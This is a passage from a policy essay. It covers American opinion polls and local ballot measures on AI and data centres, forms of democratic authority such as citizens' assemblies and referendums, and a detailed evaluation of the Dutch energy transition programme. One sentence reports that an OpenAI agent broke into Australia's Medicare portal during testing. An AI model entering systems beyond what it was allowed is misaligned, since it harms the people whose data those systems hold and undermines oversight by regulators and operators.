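The exercise led Anthropic to add a principle about people with disabilities to the constitution of its Claude 3 models in 2024. But Anthropic chose what to adopt, and the question had the same limitation as the one in Wijk bij Duurstede. Participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether the company should build a more capable one.

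In a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the AP-NORC polling centre). The share saying too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace that same month, but they can hardly have created the opinion, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found that 63% held it in February.

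About eight in ten respondents to the September survey thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports these results and notes that President Trump resists a slowdown because he fears a Chinese advantage. The public seems more patient than its government on this subject, which fits poorly with an argument that starts by assuming voters are short-sighted.

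The poll does not provide a mandate for any particular speed limit, because nobody asked respondents what they would give up for one. Someone might want slower AI development and still want new cancer drugs without delay. Elections may not provide a mandate either. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

Some Americans have voted directly on whether to restrict the data centres that AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, there were 41 local measures in 10 states to do so, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg finding that only one town had voted in favour of data centres. By late that evening, 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, according to Times Republican's *Voters across the country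 reject data centers* (2026).

Redbud Consulting's online tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes bans, caps on electricity use, votes on rezoning particular sites, and advisory questions. Citizens put some of these measures on the ballot and local governing bodies put others there, but no ministry or research institute designed these votes as a process. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters' main concerns included electricity bills and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting on these issues for years.

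Measures like these tend to appear where people are already angry, and 41 places is a tiny share of American towns and counties, so the results don't show that the country opposes AI. A voter who is worried about the electricity bill may use a chatbot every day. The votes also don't show what people think AI should be for, and a company that loses in one town can try the next county. But where the measures were binding, voters could stop something, which no Dutch platform ever did.

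### Four ways to give a direction authority

A government that wants a long-term direction for AI in its hospitals and schools could get it from an advisory arena, parliament, a citizens' assembly or a referendum. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence and makes recommendations. In the version compared here, the government must by law respond to those recommendations.

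| Arrangement | Authority | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory arena | Persuasion only | 9 to 18 months | Voters cannot remove anyone |
| Parliamentary mandate | Binding law | Months to several years | Voters can remove the lawmakers |
| Citizens' assembly with a duty to respond | A reasoned reply from the government | About half a year, plus the reply | The government must defend a refusal; the members answer to nobody |
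| Referendum | Binding or advisory, usually on a yes-or-no question | A day to vote, often a year or more to prepare | Nobody in particular answers for the result |

It matters a great deal whether politicians have to respond to citizens' recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 150 citizens in France's 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019, and by law its parliament must discuss their recommendations and give reasons when it does not follow them. Politicians there can still disagree, but they cannot stay silent, as Dutch governments could after their consultations.

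Some of the objections to a transition arena also apply to a citizens' assembly, which is a small, unelected group whose organisers choose the question and the experts. Its advantage is that members are chosen by lottery, so nobody can get a seat through the organisers' contacts or a company's standing.

These arrangements can work in sequence. Ireland's assembly began meeting in October 2016 and voted on abortion the following April. A parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and a referendum approved the change in May 2018, about 19 months after the first meeting. An education ministry could follow a similar sequence for AI. An arena would draft two or three substantially different directions, a citizens' assembly would question them, and parliament would choose one and write it into law with a numerical target and a deadline. If the arena takes 9 to 18 months, the assembly six and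 parliament a year, the whole process lasts between 27 months and three years, which is bearable for schools because they change slowly.

Three years is far too long for frontier models, so parliament would have to act first. It could give a regulator a limited power to demand tests and pause releases, which would expire after, say, two years unless parliament renewed it. The regulator could then act within days, and a citizens' assembly could examine its record before the renewal. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models was just as quick, but there was no agreed test to judge it by. The drawback is that parliament would settle the regulator's powers before most citizens had thought about them, and agencies rarely ask for their powers to be reduced.

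### Who speaks for people abroad

Parliaments and referendums represent a country's own citizens, but energy and AI policy also affect people abroad. The Dutch ministry did not want its demand for biomass to harm developing countries, but the count of platform seats does not include a category for the people who would grow the crops. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Australians had no vote on the American rules for such tests.

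A transition arena has no electorate, so it could invite foreign participants. A Dutch group on biomass, for example, might have included a farmers' organisation from an exporting country. This would have given the group better information, but two or three guests could not represent a continent, and the organisers would still have chosen them.

The Global Assembly of 2021 chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, and presented their declaration at the UN conference in Glasgow. It showed that such a body is feasible. But no government had to reply to the declaration, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

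Environmental law offers a firmer model. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify and consult the affected country, and let people there comment on the same terms as its own public. The country planning the project still makes the final decision, and the affected country cannot veto it.

A similar duty for AI would be harder to draft because a frontier model released online can affect almost every country at once, whereas a power station has identifiable neighbours. The developer's home government could still take comments from abroad before a wide release. If it found that an agent had entered another country's systems, it could notify that country within days. Under such a duty, Australia could have complained to a government as well as a company.

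## Judging whether the Dutch programme worked

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs wanted a clean, affordable and secure energy supply by 2050, new energy businesses and a better way of making policy. To judge the programme, an evaluator has to find out how much progress the country made towards each aim and how much it would have made without the programme. The evaluator can only estimate progress without the programme by using comparisons, and the available ones are rough.

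### What the programme produced

The programme's activity is the easiest thing to count. Loorbach and Kemp report that about ten people took part in 2000 and several hundred by the end of 2004, and that participants formed more than 75 coalitions around particular energy options. The ministry's transition budget reached about 80 million euros by 2005, though not all of it was new money. Brouwer gave a preliminary count of 384 projects for 2004 to 2008, with investments of 2 billion euros, 0.3 billion of it public.

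Figures like these can make a programme look more successful than it was. Loorbach and Kemp credit the Dutch programme with more than 70 experiments. But they also mention that participants had sent in about 70 proposals, and the ministry had subsidised only 48 experiments by the end of 2007, so most of the 70 were probably still plans.

There is a similar problem with Brouwer's totals. Based on those totals, companies and other partners put in nearly six euros for every public euro, which would be impressive if none of them would have invested without the subsidy. But if they would have spent two-thirds of the money anyway, each public euro brought in less than two extra euros.

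Evaluators can also easily credit the programme with things it did not cause. The government assessed 63 energy research projects by how strong Dutch expertise was and how much each could contribute to a sustainable energy system, and singled out those that scored high on both. Loorbach and Kemp concluded that this probably wasn't a result of transition thinking, despite the resemblance, because the government was already managing its energy research as a portfolio.

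They make the bolder claim that, without the programme, environmental groups would not have worked on biomass with companies they had previously opposed. They may be right, since the biomass platform gave both sides a reason to meet. But they had helped to design the approach, and they don't compare biomass with a field that had no platform.

### What happened to the energy supply

The energy system itself changed little. According to Bosman and colleagues, renewable sources supplied 2.6% of Dutch energy use in 2006 and 3.8% in 2010, while the EU average rose from 9.0% to 12.4%. The Dutch share grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 46% against 38%, but mainly because it started so low.

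The programme also did poorly on its business aim. In 2013 Wiebe Draaijer, who chaired the Social and Economic Council, told Elektor that about 400,000 people worked in sustainable energy in Germany and barely 10,000 in the Netherlands. Relative to population, Germany had about eight times as many.

Subtracting the EU's gain in renewable energy from the Dutch gain gives minus 2.2 points. That figure measures the programme's effect only if the Netherlands would otherwise have kept pace with the rest of the EU, which is doubtful. The country has almost no hydropower and little forest, which supply much of the renewable energy in Sweden and Austria. It also had a large income from natural gas, which gave the government less reason to switch quickly to renewables. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energy policy* (2016), a review of ten years of its own audits, found that gas brought in 98% of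 the 98 billion euros that the state earned under its energy budget from 2006 to 2014.

Subsidies were also unstable. The government closed its main green electricity subsidy to new applications in 2006 and opened a new scheme only in 2008. Elektor reported that the renewable share grew by 0.4 percentage points a year from 2003 to 2009 and then by only 0.1. Wind farms take several years to plan and build, so a gap in subsidies in 2006 would slow growth at about that time. The slowdown began before the transition programme closed at the start of 2011, so the closure cannot have started it.

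Four years is also a short time in which to judge a method for planning 50 years ahead. Few people now call Germany's 1990 law a failure, although it raised the renewable share of electricity by only three percentage points in its first ten years.

Finally, the ministry applied the method only in part. It skipped the arena, and Kemp and colleagues complained that established companies were too prominent. Supporters can therefore say that the Dutch never properly tested transition management. This only partly defends the method, because its inventors were available to advise and the ministry was its strongest supporter. If the ministry still could not apply the whole method, other governments would probably struggle too.

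### The comparison with Denmark

Denmark is a closer comparison than the EU average. Nielsen and Pedersen (2013) compared Dutch and Danish energy policies in 2008 in *Hvordan kan staten fremme innovation, der fører til bæredygtige energisystemer* (roughly, how the state can promote innovation that leads to sustainable energy systems). Both governments faced the same financial crisis and energy markets that year. The Dutch policy was explicitly based on transition theory, while the Danish one used a broad range of ordinary instruments.

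Nielsen and Pedersen used theory-based evaluation, in which the evaluator reconstructs the steps by which a policy is supposed to work and checks each one, without waiting decades for the final result. For transition management, they asked whether niches had appeared in which people learned, whether new participants had joined, and whether there were early signs of a transition, such as a rising share of non-fossil energy.

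A comparison of Danish and Dutch energy policy found that the Danish approach had so far produced more innovation in energy production. It attributed this more to how each country combined and carried out its policy instruments than to the theory behind them. It interpreted transition theory as allowing taxes, standards and subsidies, just as ordinary environmental economics does. It traced the Dutch government's general preference for voluntary measures to the government's wish to liberalise the energy sector.

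Denmark also had a head start, having built up a wind industry since the 1970s, so the comparison can't show that Danish instruments would have worked as well in the Netherlands. But it does count against the idea that platforms and experiments can replace taxes and rules.

The Court of Audit found evidence of this inside the Netherlands. From 1995 to 2008 the government relied largely on voluntary agreements to get manufacturers to save energy, and it weakened one agreement through side letters after companies had signed it. Manufacturers saved 0.3% to 0.4% a year, while the country as a whole saved 1.4%.

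### A new policy on top of the old one

In *Implementing transition management as policy reforms*, Kern and Howlett (2009) used the Dutch programme to study how governments change complicated mixes of policies. They distinguish four processes. In drift, a government adopts new goals but keeps its old instruments. In conversion, it uses new instruments for old goals. In layering, it adds new goals and instruments without removing any. Only replacement removes the old policy. Results depend on whether the goals and instruments in the resulting mix are compatible.

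The Dutch programme is a clear case of layering. While the platforms looked for ways to use less fossil fuel, the same ministry was trying to make the country a hub for the European gas trade. By 2010, the state-owned company Gasunie had invested 7.2 billion euros in the hub, about 16 times the 438 million that Brouwer listed for the 2008 to 2012 energy innovation agenda. The Court of Audit found that the minister had not examined whether the country needed the hub, and had hardly considered the alternatives, before he cleared the way for these investments in 2007. The government also gave coal-fired power stations extra rights to emit carbon dioxide, to compensate them for the end of a subsidy.

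Energy companies could take part in the transition programme and carry on as before. During its last years they started building three large new coal plants, one of them for Electrabel, which had been prominent in the Taskforce Energy Transition. All three opened in 2015 and 2016, and a 2019 law forbids them to burn coal from 2030.

The Dutch programme left out the falling line of the X-curve, a diagram of a new system rising while the old one breaks down. Along the falling line, companies at first keep improving the old system, then it becomes unstable, and finally governments and companies phase out what is left. The Dutch worked only on the early part of the rising line and set no end date for any fossil technology. Phasing out a technology is politically harder than supporting a new one because it creates identifiable losers, but without a phase-out, investors can reasonably conclude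 that a coal plant is still a safe investment.

*A Comparison of Energy Transition Governance*, a study of Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, similarly finds that the Dutch programme produced hundreds of experiments and extensive learning but had limited impact on mainstream energy policy, mainly because vested interests had taken the process over. The British took nearly the opposite approach, writing a long-term emissions target into law, with limits for each five-year period leading up to it and an independent committee whose reports the government must answer.

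### What replaced the programme

After 2010 the government folded the energy transition into its "top sectors" industrial policy but kept funding energy innovation. According to Dialogic's *Policy evaluation of energy innovation schemes* (2018), three new schemes provided more than 300 million euros from 2012 to 2016, compared with the 160 million the government spent on experiments and demonstration projects from 2004 to 2007. Trinomics' *Evaluation of the Dutch Topsector Energie* counts more than 130 projects in seven innovation areas, and there had also been seven platforms.

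However, the country's loss of direction was greater than its loss of subsidies. André Faaij, a professor of energy systems at Utrecht, complained in 2013 that the government wanted a fully sustainable energy supply in 2050 but had no concrete goals, timetable or targets for cutting emissions. The Court of Audit reported that the Netherlands was further from its renewable energy target than any other EU country.

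The Energy Agreement of September 2013 was meant to end this drift. Rotmans had predicted that the talks would fail because so many parties could agree only on a compromise that postponed radical change until after 2030 and kept coal and gas dominant until then. He was partly wrong. The agreement provided for closing five old coal plants and for building 4,450 megawatts of offshore wind by 2023, and the country had built roughly that much by then. He was right about gas, which remained central for years.

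The Climate Agreement and a new Climate Act followed in 2019. The Act set targets of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050, compared with 1990, and the country raised the 2030 target to 55% in 2021. *The Netherlands 2024* (2025), a review by the International Energy Agency, found the transition "accelerating rapidly" and called the Netherlands a frontrunner in renewable electricity. Emissions fell by a third, from 221 million tonnes in 1990 to 147 million in 2023, and those of the power sector halved within five years. Eurostat put the renewable share of Dutch energy use at about 17% in 2023, against about 25% for the EU, though the Dutch share has risen slightly more than the EU average since 2010.

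The IEA also listed serious problems. Fossil fuels still supplied most Dutch energy and close to half of the country's electricity, and the grid was too full to connect everyone who wanted a connection. Under the policies in place or proposed in late 2024, emissions in 2030 would be only 44% to 52% below the 1990 level, so the country was very unlikely to meet its target.

### What caused the acceleration

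Several causes were at work at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The binding targets made ministers accountable for meeting them. The government also set aside 35 billion euros for a Climate Fund covering 2022 to 2030. That is nearly 4 billion a year, about a hundred times its earlier annual spending on transition experiments and demonstration projects. A separate subsidy scheme, which pays companies the unprofitable part of a clean investment, had a budget of 11.5 billion euros for 2024 alone.

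Companies compete for that subsidy in auctions, and the cheapest way of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide wins. The Court of Audit praised the scheme because officials had corrected the faults of earlier ones. That policy learning came from running and auditing subsidies, not from the transition experiments.

The cost of offshore wind fell too. In 2018 a company won the right to build a Dutch offshore wind farm without a subsidy for its electricity, although the public still paid for the connection to the grid. The European price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from less than ten euros in 2012 to more than 80 in 2023. In the Urgenda case, the courts ordered the state to cut emissions faster, and the government shut a coal plant in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years earlier than planned.

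In 2012 an earthquake caused by gas extraction damaged houses in the province of Groningen. After years of protest, the government announced in 2018 that it would end production at the country's largest gas field, a step no platform had proposed. Production stopped in 2023.

Supporters of transition management could answer that the programme may have made the 2013 and 2019 negotiations easier. It popularised the phrase "energy transition", which the whole sector now uses, and hundreds of people from companies, government and campaign groups got to know each other through it. Its joint directorate also worked on where to put offshore wind farms and how to pay for their cables.

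However, the technologies that grew most are evidence against a large contribution from the programme. Its participants had left solar and wind power out of the first phase. The mobility platform preferred hybrid cars to battery cars and thought that a goal of one million battery cars by 2025 was unrealistic, but a coalition of campaigners, banks and energy companies persuaded ministers to support battery cars. The platform was right about the number, since the country had a little over half a million battery cars at the start of 2025, but they were spreading fast. Subsidies, tax breaks and foreign manufacturers contributed more to the growth of wind power, solar power and battery cars than the Dutch transition paths did.

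A researcher could test the claim about networks by checking how many negotiators of the two agreements had sat on a platform, and which clauses had started as platform proposals. Until someone does this, a small contribution is plausible but unproven, and the progress since 2019 is not evidence that the method worked.

The Climate Act contains one element of transition management, its reflexive step. Every year the Environmental Assessment Agency, an independent government research institute, has to publish a forecast of emissions in 2030. In 2022 it found that the country was off course. The following April the government presented 120 extra measures with a budget of 28 billion euros, and the next forecast put the target within reach for the first time, provided the government carried them out. The 2024 forecast showed the country falling short again. In earlier years, according to five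 Court of Audit reports, ministers had ignored such warnings or acted on them late.

### What would count as success for an AI programme

An education or health ministry that runs a transition programme for AI can easily report how many pilots, partners and meetings it has had, but the Dutch figures show that such counts are little help in judging whether a programme worked. Success should mean that public services use AI differently, or refuse it, because of what people learned, and that the services are freer to change course than they would have been without the programme.

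Two years is long enough to measure some of this:

| Subject | Result that would count as success after two years |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Every trial that has ended led to a published decision to adopt, change or drop the product, on the date promised |
| Endings | At least one product, contract or practice has stopped because of a trial |
| Rules | The ministry has changed some of the purchasing conditions or rules that participants reported as obstacles |
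| Dependence | More services than in a comparison group can change AI supplier, or work without AI, within 30 days |
| Ordinary budgets | Services pay for what they adopted from their normal budgets, without the programme's money |

The table has a row on endings because the Dutch programme lacked a phase-out. If a programme has run 40 trials without stopping anything, either every product was good or nobody was willing to reject one.

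The ministry would also need a comparison group, which the Dutch never had. Suppose 200 schools and clinics want to join, and the ministry picks 100 by lot to start now and lets the other 100 start in two years. At the beginning, 20% of each group can change supplier within 30 days. Two years later, 50% of the participants and 30% of those still waiting can do so. A before-and-after comparison of the participants would suggest an effect of 30 percentage points. But the waiting services improved by 10 points without the programme, so the better estimate is 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33. That estimate could be too low if the waiting services copied the participants, or too high if they put off changes until their turn came.

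A lottery cannot work for frontier models, because there are only a few developers. Instead, a regulator could ask each company to submit its release plan, including the date and the safeguards, before outside testing begins. Comparing the plan with what the company did would give some idea of whether the tests changed anything. A company might submit a careless plan in order to appear to improve, so the regulator would also need internal documents from before the tests.

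None of this can show within two years whether pupils learn more, or whether hospitals will still have a choice of suppliers in 2040. The national audit office should therefore have the data and money to return to these questions after five and ten years, even if the programme has closed by then, as the Dutch one had when the Court of Audit looked back on its decade of audits.
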